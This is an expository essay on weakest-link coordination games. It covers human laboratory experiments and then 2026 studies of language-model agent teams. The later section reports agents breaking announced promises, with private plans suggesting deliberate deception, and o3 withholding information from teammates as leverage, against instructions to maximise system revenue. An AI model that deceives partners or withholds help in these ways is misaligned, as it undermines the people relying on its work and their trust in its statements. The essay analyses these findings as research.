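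Goeree and Holt therefore changed the cost of effort while keeping the group small. Students at the University of Virginia met a new random partner in each of ten rounds and chose any effort from 110 to 170. Each student earned the lower of the two efforts, in cents, minus the cost of her own effort. Each unit of effort cost 0.25 cents in three sessions and 0.75 cents in the other three (c = 1/4 and c = 3/4, with b = 1). At either cost, the best reply is to match one's partner's effort, so a theory based only on best replies predicts no difference.

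The cost of effort had a large effect on the effort people chose. Average effort started near the middle of the range at both costs, but in the last three rounds it was 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost. Every low-cost choice in those rounds was above the midpoint of 140, and almost every high-cost choice was below it. In two longer sessions, effort moved no further towards the ends of the range after six or seven rounds, as a model with lasting noise predicts.

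That model predicts averages of 154 and 126, but Goeree and Holt had estimated the amount of noise from these same choices. They then gave the model a tougher test by applying the estimate to groups of three, for which the threshold is c = 1/3. At c = 1/2, effort fell and ended close to the predicted 129. At c = 1/10, effort rose, as predicted, but it reached 170 rather than 154 and stayed there from the seventh round on.

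The threshold predicts the direction correctly, but the model's exact averages are less reliable. The model also doesn't account for the influence of a group's history. In one of the high-cost sessions with pairs, early choices were unusually low and the final average was 112, compared with 131 and 135 in the other two.

In these experiments, all players knew one another's payoffs. In *Coordinating with Incomplete Information*, Li (2023) uses the potential to predict behavior when players know only their own. At the same costs, effort should be lower at first, but the difference should become negligible once players have converged on an equilibrium. Barbieri and Malueg's result for private costs was more pessimistic, because even the best equilibrium in their model was inefficient.

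### How large groups escape

#### Growing slowly

Firms and communities much larger than 15 people do coordinate, and Weber suggests this is because few of them start large. A pair can establish a habit of high effort, and newcomers who know about the habit can adopt it.

In Weber's model, players start with the same expectation plus some individual variation. Each player then moves part of the way from her own last choice towards the group's last minimum, with errors that shrink as she gains experience. Suppose first choices average 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Ignoring rounding and the limits of the scale, the lower of two choices averages about 4.2, and the lowest of twelve about 2.6. The large group therefore starts with a lower minimum, although its members are just as optimistic, and they all then adjust downwards. A group that starts small can add people after the errors have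 shrunk. According to the model, slower growth is better, and newcomers have to know the group's history, because otherwise their arrival makes everyone uncertain again.

To test this, Weber ran sessions with twelve students each. In five control sessions, all twelve played together for twelve rounds. In the growth sessions, two students began and the others joined on a schedule that everyone knew, so that all twelve were playing by the last few of the 22 rounds. The waiting students saw the minimum of every round in one version, while in another they waited in a different room and joined without knowing what had happened.

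No control group kept a minimum above 1, and neither did any group whose newcomers were unaware of its history. Several groups with informed newcomers kept a higher minimum, and some reached full size with everyone choosing 7.

Weber lowered every payoff in the 1990 experiment by 40 cents but kept the costs and benefits the same, so Nc/b was 6 for twelve people. Some groups stayed at the highest effort level even though, at that ratio, the potential is highest at the lowest effort level. The threshold describes where people tend to go when they don't know what to expect from each other, but it doesn't rule out a high equilibrium for a group whose members have good reason to expect one.

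#### Larger rewards

If the threshold is correct, raising b should improve coordination. Weber mentions two studies, one by Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart and one by Gary Bornstein and colleagues, in which changing the incentives improved coordination in groups of seven or eight.

Jordi Brandts and David Cooper designed a game in 2006 that makes the size of the reward easy to vary. Four people choose effort levels from 1 to 5, and each earns

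190 − 50 × (own effort) + 10 × (bonus rate) × (lowest effort)

points. At a bonus rate of 6, everyone gets 240 points if all choose 5 and 200 if all choose 1, but someone who chooses 5 while another member chooses 1 gets nothing. That is a risk of 200 points for a gain of 40. If people consider only those two levels, a player needs to be 83 per cent sure that all three others will choose 5, or 94 per cent sure of each if they choose independently. For the potential to favour the top level, the bonus rate would have to be above 20.

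#### Knowing the others

In *Measuring “Group Cohesion” to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships*, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022) used the minimum-effort game, with a bonus rate of 6, to test whether friends do better than strangers. They asked students at the University of Nottingham to come to the laboratory with three people they knew. They kept 47 of these groups of four together and mixed up the rest to form 18 groups of people who mostly didn't know each other. Every group played eight rounds.

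Afterwards, each student rated how close she felt to each of the other three on a scale from 1 to 7. Gächter and colleagues defined a group's *cohesion* as the average of the lowest ratings given by its four members. Cohesion was 3.8 for the groups of friends and 1.8 for the mixed groups, and it was closely related to how the groups played.

By the last round, 16 of the 18 mixed groups had a minimum of 1. More time probably wouldn't have helped. Eight groups of anonymous strangers played for 50 rounds, and all eight settled at the lowest effort level, six of them by the fourth round. Highly cohesive groups started with higher minimums and mostly kept them. In the last round, each additional point of cohesion was associated with a minimum about 0.55 levels higher.

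Cohesion made little difference to how well members matched one another's effort. Whether or not its members were close, a typical group wasted about 5 units of effort above its minimum in the first round and only about 1 in the last. But strangers, unlike close friends, settled on a low level of effort.

Students rated their closeness after playing, so a successful game might have raised their ratings. To check this, Gächter and colleagues had another 172 people rate each other a week before the game and again right after it. The ratings hardly changed, and a group's play had no detectable effect on them. The researchers also hired a laboratory in Birmingham to run a preregistered replication of the main experiment with 69 new groups. The relationship held, though it was somewhat weaker by the last round, at 0.4 levels per point of cohesion.

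The evidence is still correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, because nobody assigned people to be friends. The Birmingham students also reported what minimum they expected in each round and made choices that measured how much they cared about other people's earnings. These expectations explained most of the link between cohesion and effort, while concern for others' earnings explained little. That fits the rest of the evidence on this game. A player who cares only about her own money will choose the top level if she is confident that the others will, and playing with friends gives her that confidence.

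Talking helps small groups, but Weber notes that large ones often fail even when members can communicate. Gächter and colleagues also mention experiments in which leadership, or letting people choose whom to play with (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2016), made good equilibria easier to reach.

### Other combining rules in the laboratory

Some experiments replace the minimum with the median, the middle contribution, which a single low contributor barely affects. Van Huyck and colleagues did this in 1991 with groups of nine. When everyone chose the same level, payoffs were the same as before, and students lost money for being far from the median in either direction. Crawford reports that with the standard payoffs, groups almost always converged on their first-round median. Groups that started in the middle stayed there, whereas the large groups under the minimum rule had all fallen to the lowest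 level.

The combining rule may not explain the whole difference between the median and minimum games. Under the median rule, nobody in a group of nine has to worry about a single low-effort player. But the median game also penalised players for straying from the median, which pulls people towards it, and the minimum game had no such penalty.

Goeree and Holt removed the penalty, so that each member of a group of three received the median effort minus the cost of her own effort. This brings back free-riding, because if all three choose the same high effort, any one of them can drop to the lowest effort without changing the median. Average effort in the last three rounds was 157 at an effort cost of 0.1, 136 and 138 in two sessions at 0.4, and 113 at 0.6.

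Those averages are not very different from what groups of three chose under the minimum rule at similar costs, even though one player's low effort lowers the minimum but not the median. The noisy-choice model explains this because when three people choose from the same distribution, each has a one-third chance of being the lowest and a one-third chance of being in the middle, so an extra unit of effort is worth b/3 on average under both rules. With only one or two sessions at each cost, though, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

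None of these experiments uses the geometric mean, and none allows a player to choose zero effort. If the 1990 experiment had used the geometric mean with the same payoffs, a student who dropped to 1 while the other 14 stayed at 7 would have lowered the joint result only from 7 to 6.1. Her own payoff would have risen from $1.30 to $1.73, and the others would have received $1.13 each. Under the minimum, the same choice lowers her payoff to $0.70 and theirs to $0.10. A large group would probably fall to the lowest effort under either rule, so the final level of effort wouldn't show which rule was in use. Under the geometric mean, members would cut their effort because doing so raises their own payoff, and under the minimum, because they fear that someone else will.

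An experiment could distinguish between the rules by planting a low contributor in groups of four. With b = 0.60 and c = 0.10, b is above Nc, so the potential favours the top level under all the rules. One member would work for the experimenter and always choose 1, and the others would know this. If the remaining three are selfish, they should stay at 7 under the arithmetic mean, settle at about 5 under the geometric mean, and drop to 1 under the minimum.

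## Teams of language-model agents

In 2026, several research groups gave language models the kinds of games that economists had given to students. Each *agent* in these experiments is a copy of a model that reads the rules, sends a choice or a message, and reads what the others did. Researchers can run hundreds of teams, replace one member with a weaker model, and read the notes an agent writes before it acts.

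An agent may contribute little because it is unable to do its part, because it earns more by holding back (self-interest), or because it is willing to match the others but expects little from them (pessimism). All three can lower the minimum contribution equally, but they need different remedies. Inability calls for a better model, self-interest for a different payoff, and pessimism for a reason to expect more from the others.

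### Effort under the minimum rule

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, had 41 models play the minimum-effort game. All were open-weight models, which anyone can download, from twelve families including Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Ten copies of one model, in two groups of five, chose efforts from 0 to 10 for five rounds. Each earned

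2 × (lowest effort among all ten) − (own effort)

Any effort level is an equilibrium if every agent chooses it, as Kumar and colleagues say in their text, although their summary table lists only zero, the safest one. Their measure of cooperation runs from 0 at the best joint outcome to 1 at "Nash", so in this game both ends of the scale are equilibria. An agent choosing between efforts of 0 and 10 should choose 10 if it thinks each of the other nine agents is at least 93 per cent likely to do the same.

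Most models chose high effort levels. Play was within 20 per cent of the optimum in 64 per cent of cases, whereas large groups of students usually fall to the lowest effort. Some of the smallest models, such as Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-1B, averaged between 9.9 and 10. Three larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-4, averaged between 6.1 and 9.5.

The agents' high effort is not good evidence that they were confident in the others. The same small models took 9.5 to 10 of a possible 10 units from a shared pool, where taking 10 is the selfish choice. In a third game, they contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round towards a target that ten players could reach by contributing 1 each. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models don't distinguish between the games. An agent that answers "10" in every game looks like a perfect cooperator under the minimum rule, but it may not have understood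 the rule. The instructions also told the agents that everyone choosing 10 was the best outcome.

Average effort is also a poor predictor of a group's earnings, because the average payoff is twice the minimum effort minus the average effort. When ten agents average 9.5, the average payoff is 8.5 if half choose 9 and half choose 10, but only 0.5 if nine choose 10 and one chooses 5.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, report payoffs as well. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five, with efforts from 0 to 5 and a payoff of

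3 × (lowest effort) − 2 × (own effort)

Any effort level shared by all agents is again an equilibrium, and each agent's payoff equals that level. High effort is riskier here because an agent that chooses 5 instead of 0 could gain 5 or lose 10. Before choosing, each agent wrote a private plan and then announced a non-binding effort level to the group. There were 20 groups per model, and each group played ten rounds.

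The Claude agents all chose 5 in every round and earned 5.00. The Llama agents earned an average of 2.44 and the GPT agents 0.62. In 200 rounds for each model, the highest payoff any agent received was 4 for Llama and 3 for GPT. These were also the highest minimum contributions any group reached, because the lowest contributor always earns exactly the minimum.

### Self-interest or pessimism?

Shi and colleagues also gave these models an additive game. Each agent starts with 5 tokens and can put any number of them into a common pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. A contributed token returns only 0.3 to the agent that gave it, so a selfish agent gives nothing. Everyone earns 5 if nobody gives and 7.50 if everyone gives everything. The average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution, so we can calculate the average contribution from the average payoff.

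| Model | Weakest link: average payoff | Weakest link: promises broken | Public goods: average payoff | Public goods: average contribution | Public goods: promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 0% | 5.59 | 1.2 | 20% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.44 | 25% | 5.38 | 0.8 | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.62 | 15% | 5.15 | 0.3 | 26% |

Comparing the two games helps separate self-interest from pessimism about the other agents. In the additive game, a selfish agent gives nothing, whatever it expects from the others, while an unselfish agent gives everything, because each token adds 1.5 to the group's total no matter what the others give. In the weakest-link game, both selfish and unselfish agents do best by matching the lowest effort they expect from the others.

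In the first round, every Claude agent broke its promise and gave nothing in the additive game, but promised 5 tokens and gave 5 in the weakest-link game. Selfish agents behave this way when they are confident in one another, and these agents were told to maximise their own payouts. However, the Claude agents' average contribution to the common pool later rose to about 2.1 tokens, so pure selfishness doesn't explain their behaviour across all ten rounds.

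The GPT agents gave little in both games. Self-interest can explain this in the additive game but not in the weakest-link game, where a selfish agent gains by matching high effort. The mixed groups suggest that the GPT agents were pessimistic about their partners' effort. A single GPT agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 3.79 when it announced first and 4.76 when it announced last, which it could only do by choosing high efforts. Payoffs within a group differ only because efforts differ, and the GPT agent earned slightly less than the Claude agents, so its average effort was slightly higher than theirs. The model could evidently play the game well when its partners promised high effort and delivered it.

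One confident member helped a group of four GPT agents much less. A Claude agent there earned 1.45 when it announced first and 0.78 when it announced last.

The agents also rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 after every round, but these ratings don't measure pessimism about effort. GPT agents gave each other an average of 3.74 in the weakest-link game. By the last round they were breaking only 11 per cent of their promises, but they still earned just 0.64 because the efforts they promised were low.

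The count of broken promises also needs careful reading, because it includes agents that did more than they promised. In a third game, about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents nearly always announced the selfish choice and then made the cooperative one. About three-quarters of the broken promises in the weakest-link game, and more than nine-tenths of those in the additive game, already appeared in the agents' private plans, which suggests they were deliberate. But Shi and colleagues warn that these plans are generated text and may not reveal what actually produces the model's choice.

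### From games to scientific reports

Kumar and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's play predicts how well it works in a team. They had their 41 models analyse data on ecology, industrial sensors, medical markers and mineral resources. Four teams of two or three agents took turns preparing the data, building a statistical model, evaluating it and writing a report, on one shared budget. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the reports.

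One standard deviation more effort in the weakest-link game was associated with a small gain in the accuracy of reports (0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the average was about 0.26). It was also associated with losses of 0.039 in quality and 0.096 in completeness. When the researchers estimated the models' play separately from the reports, the loss in completeness shrank to 0.022 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

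These estimates are less certain than their narrow error margins suggest. The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions but only 41 underlying scores for weakest-link effort, one for each model. The six games also overlap. Two nearly identical ones, in which agents take from a shared pool with or without the threat of punishment, have coefficients of +0.65 and −0.52 for quality. Such large coefficients with opposite signs suggest that the regression can't separate the two games' effects.

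The most consistent predictor was a game based on Kremer's O-ring production chain. Each agent takes up to 10 units from a shared pool to build its own quality, and a group's output depends on the product of its five members' qualities. If both groups' output reaches a threshold, all ten agents receive 20, minus what they took. Success requires the fewest units when every agent takes 6, which leaves each with 14. Taking 6 each is an equilibrium, since an agent that took 5 would save 1 and lose 20. Taking zero each is also an equilibrium, and the summary table again lists only that one.

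Models that took more units wrote worse reports on all three measures. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models which "withdraw from joint processes" perform worse, but this confuses two meanings of "withdraw", because in this game a model contributes by withdrawing units from the pool. A model with a low average may have been thrifty or may have given up, so the result doesn't show that willingness to invest in multiplicative work makes a model a better teammate.

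### A weaker model in one role

Inability is easiest to study when no agent gains by holding back. In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a software team of five agents: a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. They had the team write the game Snake and scored the result on six functions. With Alibaba's Qwen Plus in every role, the team completed all six functions every time. They then replaced one member at a time with the older and weaker Qwen1.5-32B and ran each team about ten times.

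| Weaker member | Effect on completion | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Fell to zero | Much code, none of it a working game |
| Architect | Fell significantly | Much higher cost, slightly lower efficiency |
| Product manager or project manager | Fell to varying degrees | Efficiency and cost also suffered |
| Tester | Fell | Lower cost and higher efficiency |

The tester's result looks odd, but a weak tester finds fewer faults, so the engineer spends less time fixing them.

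The weak engineer produced enough text or code to count as a high contributor by volume, but none of it was usable. The effect on the team was the same as if it had quit. The damage also exceeded the benefit of teamwork. The best single model working alone completed 95 per cent of the functions, so teamwork added at most 5 percentage points, while one weak engineer reduced the team's completion rate from 100 per cent to zero.

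When Xu and colleagues next weakened several members together, the team's performance was close to the product of the separate effects. For example, if a weak architect alone left 70 per cent of the completion rate and a weak project manager alone left 80 per cent, the two together would leave about 56 per cent. Under the minimum rule, they would leave 70 per cent. An additive rule doesn't fit either, because the engineer's contribution would have to account for the whole completion rate, and a weak architect then couldn't have reduced it.

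The result therefore looks multiplicative, as in the O-ring chain, but it can't show whether the rule is a plain product or a geometric mean. Suppose two of five members have qualities s and t, and the rest have a quality of 1. The geometric mean is then s^(1/5) × t^(1/5), which is also the product of the two results the team would get if only one of those members were weak. To separate the rules, the researchers would need to measure each member's quality independently or change the size of the team. The evidence on completion is also thin, because only the teams with two and three weak members tested the rule. The researchers weakened the engineer fourth, after which completion was zero anyway.

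### Agents that withhold free help

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested agents that lose nothing by contributing. Ten agents hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks, and every task needs four particular pieces. Agents can ask for pieces, send copies and submit finished tasks as often as they like. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. Sending a piece neither earns nor loses money, and every agent has instructions to maximise the revenue of the whole system. A simple program that asks, sends and submits at every opportunity finishes 204 tasks over 20 rounds.

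The total is a sum over tasks, but a task counts only once all four of its pieces arrive, so one agent that sends nothing can greatly reduce the total. Consider a case where the pieces start evenly divided and nine agents play perfectly, but the tenth never sends anything. About 35 per cent of possible tasks need at least one of the tenth agent's ten pieces. Agents get a new task only when they finish an old one, so the nine soon have lists full of tasks they cannot finish. Each of them finishes about 4 tasks instead of 20, while the tenth still finishes its own 20, and the total falls from about 200 to 53. If the tenth agent instead sent everything a round late, it would only slow the others down.

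All ten agents in the experiment ran on the same model. Yadav and colleagues tried to separate inability from unwillingness by automating half the exchange. When the software answers every request, a low score means the agents are bad at asking or submitting. When the software makes the requests, a low score is supposed to mean they withhold information. The table gives the results as percentages of the 204 tasks.

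| Model | Normal play | Replies automated | Requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 89 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 80 | 91 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 92 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 75 | 70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 95 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 26 | 86 |
| o3 | 17 | 95 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 14 | 30 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini were mostly unable to do the task, since they did badly even with guaranteed replies. OpenAI's o3 could clearly ask for information and submit work, but its private notes suggest that it withheld information on purpose. About 39 per cent of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

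The evidence of withholding is much weaker for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50 to 17 per cent when the software made requests on its behalf. Withholding alone can't explain that drop, because o3-mini had answered 95 per cent of requests in normal play. With automated requests it still answered 77 per cent, but it submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks it could have finished, down from 95 per cent. The large number of requests apparently disrupted the rest of its work. Only 0.1 per cent of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage.

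Ordinary self-interest doesn't explain o3's behaviour either, because withholding earned it nothing directly. Keeping a bargaining chip makes sense only for an agent that expects others to refuse help unless it has something to trade, an expectation that would be too pessimistic in this setting. o3 may instead have been trying to beat the other agents. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, although a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, to 49 per cent of the maximum. Spelling out the three steps of asking, sending and submitting raised its output by 83 per cent.

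Across the eight models, output had almost no correlation with a general ability rating (0.16), although the paper's title suggests that more capable models cooperate less. The contrast between o3 and o3-mini is striking but involves only one pair of models. Models stronger than any in these four experiments now exist and may behave differently.

### What an agent expects from the others

| Experiment | Inability | Self-interest | Pessimism |
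|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, games | Partly, if a model answers alike in every game | Partly, by comparing games | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Partly, in mixed groups | Yes, in the additive game | Indirectly, by comparing games and groups |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Yadav and colleagues | Yes, by automating replies | Only through the response to a bonus | No |

None of these experiments directly measured how much an agent expected the others to contribute. Researchers could ask the agents, as Gächter's team asked students in Birmingham. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses a method that doesn't rely on an agent's answer. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity just as it chose a move, to read its estimate of the opponent's strategy separately from the move.

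Even a correct estimate might not explain why an agent contributed little. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites work in which models held a correct belief or plan and then acted against it. An agent can therefore contribute little even when it expects its teammates to contribute a lot and would gain by matching them.

Uncertainty about others can also stop an agent from acting at all. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents tried to hit a target number together and got feedback only on their combined result. Agents running on the reasoning model Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in circles without acting. The paper attributes this to uncertainty about what the others would do, not to faulty logic. In a weakest-link team, such an agent would have the same effect as one that quit, even though it was neither selfish nor expecting the worst.

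Larger groups may make this harder. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared people with language models in a similar guessing game. Both did worse as groups grew, and the decline was often steeper for the models. Some people, but no agents, kept the same guess for a whole game, especially in large groups, which left fewer players who had to adjust to one another. Kumar and colleagues found no effect of group size, but they pooled six games, so they could have missed an effect in the weakest-link game alone.

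No later study appears to have repeated the weakest-link experiments. The closest is *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, from October 2026, in which six players risk a collective loss if their total contributions fall short of a threshold. The other five can therefore make up for a low contributor.
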